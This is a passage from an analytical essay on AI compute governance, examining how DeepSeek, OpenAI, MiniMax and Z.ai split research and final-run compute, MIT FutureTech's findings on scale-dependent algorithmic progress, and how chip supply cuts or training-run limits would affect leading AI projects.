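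By October 2026 some measures were more favorable to China. 阮 (2026), in *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低*, relays a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the American lead in performance had shrunk to a record low of 3%. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, and it can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, as it did for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on ARC-AGI-3. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests of that model suggested an advantage in price more than in ability.

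DeepSeek's own decisions are better evidence of what it thinks a small budget can do. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays Chinese reporting that a training run failed badly in mid-2025 and that shortages of compute and cash led DeepSeek to postpone work on generating images and other media. In April 2026 the company, which had always relied on High-Flyer's money, began looking for outside investors. Unnamed insiders told Chinese reporters that it wanted the money partly to train larger models. It raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, that autumn. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that it also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is 78 times the number of chips it used to train V3, although the chips are not equivalent.

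DeepSeek is now spending heavily on hardware, even though it has the strongest claim of any company to have shown that AI needs little of it. It might want many of the new chips for serving customers. But if the insiders are right that it also wants bigger training runs, the spending is good evidence for the continuous view.

### Followers and leaders

V3 and R1 show that a follower can come close to the leading models with modest hardware. A cluster of 2,048 chips costs about $61 million at the $30,000 per chip that Lambert used for an H100. It needs around 3 megawatts at Colossus's rate of power use per chip, as much as 2,500 American households. A cluster that size is easy to overlook among ordinary data centers, so outsiders who watched only the giant sites could miss a follower like DeepSeek.

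But a follower can learn from the leader's work. Before it released R1, DeepSeek knew from OpenAI that long reasoning worked, and its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lambert expected many teams to reproduce o1's methods at a tenth of the cost, simply because they now knew it was possible. A supply cut against the leader would slow such followers too, since they would have less to copy.

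DeepSeek's efficiency shows how much a leading project could do with the chips it already has. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could supply as much chip time as V3's final run used in just over an hour and a half. With half of them on research, OpenAI could do about seven runs of that size every day. DeepSeek's record can't show whether a leading project could keep advancing without new chips, because DeepSeek was never clearly in the lead.

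If experiments the size of V3's training run are enough to find the next major improvement, a supply cut would hardly slow the search. But if the improvement appears only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the size of V3's, the same half of OpenAI's chips could complete one such run roughly every four days. A laboratory that needed hundreds of these runs would soon want more hardware.

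## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, a smaller final run and a larger research budget

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). DeepSeek had made a strong model with a small final training run while following other labs. OpenAI did something similar as a leading lab, but its spending on research compute rose steeply at the same time.

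### How post-training replaced pre-training

GPT-4.5 was a very large pre-trained model, and many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If GPT-5 had followed the old scaling pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times what GPT-4 used.

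OpenAI instead put its effort into post-training. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that with them a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance, and illustrates the saving with round numbers:

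| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The developer spends the same $2 million on post-training in both rows, but spends it more effectively, and the total falls by a factor of 9.2. Under the supply cut calculated earlier, a project has a ninth of its planned compute after two years. A saving this large would make up for that shortfall, at least for the final run.

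These figures don't come from OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the benchmark. The $200 million is also well below Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cost, which is slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. GPT-5 also differs from the $22 million model in the table, which only matches the expensive one, because OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could to do better.

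Which compute to count for GPT-5 is also unclear, because a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did this, some of the compute behind GPT-5 went into the larger model and isn't included in GPT-5's own total.

### Why a cheaper run can need more experiments

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the experimental compute to do this. Developers have to test which problems and rewards improve a model. In each test the model works through many tasks, which takes more compute if the model is larger. Collecting good training problems also takes months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI was in a hurry.

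OpenAI could run around ten trials on a model a tenth of the size for the price of one at full size. In Epoch AI's illustration, the smaller final run saves $180 million, so the project costs more if the extra experiments cost more than that. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI could instead have trained a large model and then taught a small one to imitate it.

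*R&D compute* here means all the compute a company uses for research and training, including final runs. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors, which listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of research compute at $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the 2024 total was $7 billion, and the projected rise was 29% instead of 80%.

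Later evidence suggests that the projection was about right or too low. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the technology writer Ed Zitron reports audited figures that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's research and development expense, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of it, about $8 billion, went to R&D. The Microsoft payments and Epoch AI's estimate differ by more than $2 billion, but both are well above $5 billion.

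Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's growing budget that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. That is plausible, but a company's yearly budget is a poor measure of one model's cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so over a third of the year's spending came afterwards, and the money also paid for other products and future models.

### Where the research compute went

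Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the $5 billion for 2024 went to the final runs of models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3-preview and the video generator Sora Turbo.

Most of that tenth was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster, which it judged partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of each range (the geometric mean) gives

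63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The run's estimated cost ranges from $130 million, with every input at its low end, to $1.2 billion, with every input at its high end. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget, so it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs took a minority of that budget, though the exact share is uncertain.

The other nine-tenths included experiments, basic research and the generation of training data. It may also have included full-size training runs for models that OpenAI never released, since a failed successor to GPT-4 would count as research under this definition.

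Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before it comes out. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

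cost = FLOP / (chip's maximum FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. As a check, at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the formula puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training at about $4.8 million, compared with the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported.

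| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on released models' final runs | Implied cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

To see how much their assumptions mattered, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing utilization, price and any undisclosed training compute at random from plausible ranges. The results varied widely. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is biased downward because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them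 in the budget.

Some errors would push the shares the other way. Z.ai's disclosed figure leaves out computers it owns, so its true R&D compute was probably higher and its final-run share lower. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million of R&D compute for only the last three of the four quarters in the table, and if that is right, the 22.6% is too high. The article's assumed utilization for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that training about three times as expensive.

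None of this is likely to turn a minority into a majority, but the evidence is too weak to support much comparison of the three companies.

### Does discovery need the hardware?

These shares fit at least two explanations. Finding an improvement may take several times as much hardware as using it, in which case a project that could not buy chips would soon run short of new ideas that worked. Or companies may simply have run as many experiments as their chips allowed.

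OpenAI spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax outside the final runs of released models, and 24 times as much as Z.ai. Yet the two smaller companies did not put a much larger share of their budgets into experiments, as they would have had to if finding a good method took a fixed amount of experimentation. A laboratory that lost half its chips would also drop its least promising experiments first, so it would probably lose less than half of its discoveries.

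Still, a company that uses its existing chips for research gives up the chance to serve customers with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and an estimated two-thirds or more went to training, research and its own use of Claude. At the time, customers wanted more than it could supply, and the $2.4 billion of compute it used to serve them brought in $16.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic evidently expects a great deal from its research compute, but the filing doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so it doesn't show which of them Anthropic values so highly.

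MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much in the first half of the year. This also suggests that researchers can't easily substitute for chips, since otherwise we would expect these companies to spend relatively more on researchers.

Spending is also different from calculation. Chips often sit idle during research, while people fix errors or wait for the next job, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money at 30% utilization, and everything else takes 90% at 10% utilization. Final runs then account for

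(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

of the operations. For a supply cut the share of spending is the better guide, since a waiting chip is unavailable for other work. But it also means that a project under pressure has some slack. It could get more experiments out of the same machines by scheduling them better, and perhaps by having people or AI systems choose them more carefully.

A follower like DeepSeek can skip some of the leader's experiments by copying, so Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But MiniMax's higher share may be due to a single video model, and Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. These shares are therefore weak evidence of how much followers save, and DeepSeek's record is better evidence.

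I expect experiments to limit a leader's progress, because a leader has less to copy, and Anthropic's choices are the strongest sign of this. To settle how well a supply cut works, we would need to know how much a leading laboratory could cut its experiments before its progress slowed noticeably, but nobody has published that figure.

### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI expected the smaller final run to be a temporary change. In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be so large a part of the total that multiplying it would add a lot of compute. It thought the forecast might fail if good training text or suitable reinforcement learning problems ran short.

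OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. According to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), an OpenAI research executive said that the company used this many chips for the pre-training itself, so the large run was not limited to post-training.

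There is no reliable public estimate of Astra's training compute. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but cites no source for the duration. The cost is that duration multiplied by the number of chips and an assumed hourly price.

A rough comparison is possible without it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were Grace Blackwells. If they were GB200s, which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100s each, 100,000 of them equal about 253,000 H100s. At the top of Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 was trained on 100,000 H100s for 165 days. At the same utilization, Astra's cluster could do that much work in about 65 days and match the middle estimate in about 30. Epoch AI's forecast was therefore probably right, provided OpenAI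 kept the whole cluster running for at least a month or two.

OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Anyone who estimates the run's compute will have to decide whether to include the compute those models used.

The larger run put OpenAI only slightly ahead. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Astra scored 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it trailed Fable in software engineering. On the whole, the sequence from GPT-4.5 to Astra favors the continuous view, because a better method let OpenAI use a smaller run for one generation before it returned to larger runs. But a project that needed only that one generation could have managed without the larger cluster.

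### Limits on one run and limits on all compute

Governments can limit the compute used in a single training run or the total compute a project has. GPT-5 shows the weakness of limiting only the final run, which is often what people mean when they discuss compute thresholds. In Epoch AI's illustration, a limit at half of GPT-4.5's training compute would have banned the $202 million model and allowed the $22 million model that performs as well. It also would not have restricted the experiments on small models that made the cheaper one possible.

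Suppose a project has 100 units of R&D compute and plans to use 10 on its final run. The table shows what happens if the project protects its final run wherever it can and takes no chips from customers.

| Restriction | Final run | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| Final run limited to half the planned size | 5 | 95 |
| Total compute halved | 10 | 40 |
| One year of the supply cut worked out earlier | 10 | 23 |

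A limit on the final run frees compute for research, which may then find a way to do more within the limit. This kind of limit takes effect immediately and works best against abilities that appear only in very large runs. A limit on total compute allows the next large run but takes away most of the compute for other research. MIRI's proposal combines the two, since it would also monitor much smaller runs and nearly all large collections of chips.

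Inspectors could enforce a limit on total compute mainly by counting chips, but to enforce a limit on training runs they would also have to know what the chips are doing. That may be fairly easy to tell when tens of thousands of chips work on one job for months, but it is much harder with short experiments. Anthropic uses one shared pool of compute for research, training and customers, so a count of its machines would not show which of these they were being used for.

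A supply cut limits a leading project's total compute, and the effect would probably come late. After a year the project could still have enough compute for the final run it had planned, and it might release its next model almost on schedule. The shortage would affect the models after that, because the project would have had only a quarter of the compute it had planned for researching how to build them. How much this slowed the project would depend on whether small experiments could replace large ones.

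## The MIT experiments on where algorithmic gains come from

Forecasts of how long a limit on compute would constrain an AI project often assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. A project with a fixed stock of chips can expect that decline to continue if it comes from a steady supply of new ideas that work at any scale of training. But in November 2025 MIT FutureTech, a laboratory that studies trends in AI and computing, published experiments suggesting that the decline comes instead from a few older ideas whose benefits increase as training runs grow. In that case, much of the decline would stop when the hardware stopped growing.

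### The estimate they set out to explain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) arrived at the threefold figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict standard collections of text. To these they fitted the formula

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

L is the *loss* (prediction error), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year, and Y₀ is a reference year. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited training text. Both terms shrink over time even if N and D stay the same, and this decline represents better algorithms. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

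The MIT group estimates the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. A halving time of eight months would compound to about 93,000 times over those 11 years, so 22,000 corresponds to nine and a half years of the trend. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the halving time, since 14 months would give a total gain of about 700 times and 5 months would give nearly 90 million.

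The formula also assumes that a year of progress helps a small training run by the same factor as a large one. Ho and colleagues tried versions without this assumption, and some fitted the historical data almost as well. The data therefore couldn't show whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, called an *ablation*, the researchers replaced one part with an older version, retuned the training, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

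| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Better rescaling of the numbers passing through the network | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| A better way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| A better function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

The group built a "retro" transformer with four of the improved parts in their older forms. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An old part probably does worse in a model designed around a newer one than it did in its original setting, so ablations exaggerate what each improvement contributed.

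The group then compared the modern transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the transformer, which processes text one token after another. Switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in these small runs. For improvements that are hard to test at this size, the group used estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these factors came to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

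### How a gain can grow with compute

The group then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. Both improved with more compute, but the transformers improved faster.

A small difference in the rate of improvement can become a large difference in compute. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss (the part that a perfect model could remove) falls as a × C^(−0.05) with an old method and as b × C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is training compute. The old method matches the new one when

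a × C_old^(−0.05) = b × C_new^(−0.06),

which gives

C_old = (a/b)²⁰ × C_new^1.2.

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old / C_new, so

gain = k × C_new^0.2,

where k is the constant (a/b)²⁰. If the new method's compute rises 100,000-fold, the gain rises by a factor of 100,000^0.2, which is 10. In general, the exponent is the new method's rate divided by the old one's, minus 1. When the rates are equal the exponent is zero, and the gain is the same at every size.

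OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were about 100,000 times the sixteen H100s that MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored. If both were used for the same training time, an idea of this kind would multiply OpenAI's compute by a factor ten times larger than it would for the owner of sixteen H100s.

The measured difference was larger than in this example. Gundlach and colleagues found rates of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows as compute to the power 0.39. A 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by nearly 90. The table's values are calculated from their fitted curves with rounded exponents, so the largest are rough.

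| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600× |

This helps explain why published figures for the transformer disagree so much. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, treats the transformer as worth almost two years of average progress, or about the factor of 7.2 that MIRI's proposal cites. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 20 to 50 from the translation tests in the original transformer paper. The gain depends on the size of the training run, so no single figure is right for all runs.

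### How two changes add up to thousands

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 DeepMind found that a more even split works better, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Under the formula the MIT group uses, the same developer would use 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text.

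The two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ FLOP. Kaplan's rule does worse in larger runs because it gives the model too little training text. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute the group assumes for 2023, switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

In the original version of the paper, these two changes together came to about 2,700 times. The remaining improvements multiplied that by about 2.6, for a total of 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues also gave that total in their 2026 conference abstract. A later revision of the paper lowers it:

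352 (LSTM to Kaplan's transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The factors multiply, so the group compares their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the revised total and the two changes together for 88%. Their share is so high because their gains had grown very large by 2023, while the other improvements cut compute by about the same factor in large runs as in small ones.

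The revised total works out to 2.1-fold progress per year. For someone training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group estimates a total of only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density every two years, would bring in a decade.

Much of the measured progress, then, may involve no new ideas. If a developer trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers and compares each one with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year. If the developer compares the same models with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2x, because the paper assumes a constant gain from experts.

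*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, estimates how fast algorithms improve when compute doesn't grow, as would be the case for a project short of chips. Using figures from the original paper, it puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400 times if compute grows as it did, but only 155 times if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so a project that already had the transformer would have seen much slower progress.

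### Weak points in the extrapolation

The group's LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so only the first row of the table above lies fully within the range of the experiments. The 2023 figures assume that both curves stay straight for another five orders of magnitude or more. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the two rates 25% smaller or larger. With the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another way of varying the difference gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two big changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the total.

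The final experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so with better settings the LSTM might keep up with the transformer for longer. On the other hand, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, too few to show any advantage that transformers have with long texts.

The result also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023, which comes from a trend through many notable models. GPT-4 used about 1,500 times as much. If the fitted curves held that far, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would be about 17 times larger than at the assumed compute. Coming within a factor of 3 or 7 of the 22,000 estimate is therefore weak confirmation, because an equally reasonable choice of compute would have given a result above it.

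Mixtures of experts may also belong among the scale-dependent changes. The MIT group counted them as a constant 2-times gain. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain grows with compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* argued that many comparisons understate the gain because they don't let each design use its own best ratio of text to parameters. DeepSeek relied on mixtures of experts for much of its saving, so some of that saving may have depended on the size of its run.

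### Better data

The experiments also hold the training text fixed. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that the main improvement has been in that text, as developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered pages and text generated by other models.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 times over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 times. Using both gave about 15 times, well below the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

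That is a 1.57-fold improvement per year with compute held fixed, starting from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The result supports the MIT group's claim that algorithms improve slowly for small users, although it gives data a much larger role. Dwarkesh Patel and Han caution that filtering probably helps small models most, because mediocre text does little harm to large ones. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

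Larger models provide contrary evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, yet the newer one did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho's calculation for this test implies progress of two- to fivefold a year with no growth in the final training run. DeepSeek's V4-Flash also did better than V3 with less pre-training compute. Better data, distillation from larger models and newer methods can explain gains between two runs of equal size, but scale-dependent ideas from before 2020 can't.

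The MIT study also excludes post-training. Ho points out that models improved a great deal while training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also gains from scale, since it needs a model that sometimes succeeds, but nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with model size.

### Rival estimates of the yearly rate

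Other estimates of algorithmic progress, several of which Ho collects, are much higher than the MIT group's. A 2025 follow-up study that he co-wrote found sixfold progress a year by its main method. Scher, of the MIRI proposal, published a separate estimate the same year, with a best guess of 20-fold. Ho's own guess, including post-training, is tenfold.

The table's last column repeats the earlier calculation for MIRI's proposed training ceiling using these rates. GPT-4's training compute was 20 times the ceiling.

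| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Stated range | Years until GPT-4's ability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 6.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2.1× | | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (updated) | 2.7 |
| Ho's 2025 follow-up study | 6× | 2–50× | 1.7 |
| Ho's own guess | 10× | 2–50× | 1.3 |
| Scher | 20× | 2–200× | 1.0 |

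The rates measure different things. The first two cover pre-training alone. Most of the higher ones come from tracking how little compute successive models needed to reach a given score, so they also include gains from better data and some post-training. With this method, a single model can change the result a lot. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

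Another problem is that the fitted models assume all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate.

Distillation also inflates the high rates, because the compute reported for a small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. Under a worldwide ban on large training runs, developers could keep distilling from existing large models but would have no new ones to use. Threefold progress remains a reasonable middle value for existing conditions. It is probably too high if nobody's compute grew, though the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b suggests that progress would be unlikely to stop. Most models of how fast AI could improve itself use these rates as inputs, so their results are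 uncertain too.

### What it costs to find an improvement

An idea may need a large training run to deliver its benefit and still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he added up the compute used in every experiment in the paper that introduced it.

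The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, running at the speed Meta got from its chips when it trained Llama 3.1, could repeat all of them in about two hours. The experiments for FlashAttention, which does the transformer's central calculation while moving less data, took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a day and a half on the same H100s. A quarter of the improvements were faster ways to calculate an identical result, so they needed almost no training compute, though some needed many chips for a short time.

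Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than training GPT-2 took, or more than eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This count leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that an improvement built on, later tests at full size, and everything that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less hardware would have designed experiments that used less compute. A bigger problem is that Barnett weights every improvement equally. Half of them, including the transformer, would have survived. But if the MIT group is right, two improvements matter more than all the rest combined, so we learn little from that share without knowing which improvements it includes.

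Among algorithmic improvements that took a significant amount of compute to discover, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP to discover, and at that point a limit on compute could slow research. But as with OpenAI's research budget, the trend partly reflects what researchers could afford.

Sanderson and colleagues looked for improvements that don't require large scale. They trained two sizes of a model similar to GPT-2 for the same number of steps, with and without several changes. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

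| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescaling the network's internal numbers) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (a newer way to represent word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (storing less for each earlier token) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (referring back to only some earlier tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

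They concluded that progress would continue even if everyone's compute were frozen, because the first three rows show gains in small models. This is partly true, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Although two sizes are too few to establish a trend, they give little support to the claim that these gains don't depend on scale. The changes in the last two rows did better in the larger model, where they nearly matched the baseline. A laboratory that could train only the smaller model would have rejected both.

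Tests on small models can also make an idea look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Both kinds of error give an advantage to those who can run large tests.

### Who can use a scale-dependent idea

On the continuous view, these results strengthen the position of anyone who controls hardware. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on chips or energy could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the gains would be smaller and researchers would have trouble recognizing the best ideas.

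Forethought argues that if past gains depended mostly on growing compute, a firm ceiling on training runs would stay effective for longer than the threefold trend implies, and the case for MIRI's proposed ban on research would be weaker. It also argues that restricting research while letting compute grow would work less well, because in large runs even a clumsy version of a strong idea would be obviously better. The first claim depends on low estimates like the MIT group's. If Scher's 20-fold rate is closer to the truth for models under the ceiling, the research ban is as necessary as MIRI says.

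Scale dependence gives outsiders much less leverage over a project that is already large. After one year, the supply cut worked out earlier leaves a project with a third of its planned compute. If the project finds an idea whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's, it gets (1/3)^0.39, or 65%, of the multiplier it would have had with the planned hardware. After two years it gets 43%. Someone with sixteen chips, by comparison, gets about 1% of OpenAI's multiplier. Scale dependence therefore makes limits that stop anyone from building up a large stock of chips much more effective, but it adds little to a supply cut imposed after a project has built one.

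The same mathematics can also support the sudden-takeover view. Suppose someone finds an idea that gives no gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP but has the transformer's advantage in slope. It would be equivalent to using about 200 times the compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 3,000 times at 10²⁷. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks. The transformer's gain arrived over several years because developers had to wait for bigger clusters, but a leading project could now get most of such a gain in its next run.

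Noticing the idea might not take much hardware either. The MIT group detected the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight old chips. This shows that small runs can reveal a large advantage, although the group knew what they were looking for, and a researcher with hundreds of candidates would have to test them all at several sizes.

Such ideas have been rare. The study covers eleven years and includes only one change of architecture with this kind of effect, plus one correction to how developers divided their budgets. Forethought argues that the past may be a poor guide, because larger runs make it possible to use methods that would not have been useful before. This argument is speculative, but it applies most to the few projects with the largest stocks of chips, which a cut in supply would also take longest to affect.

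## US chip controls on Chinese laboratories as a test of withholding hardware

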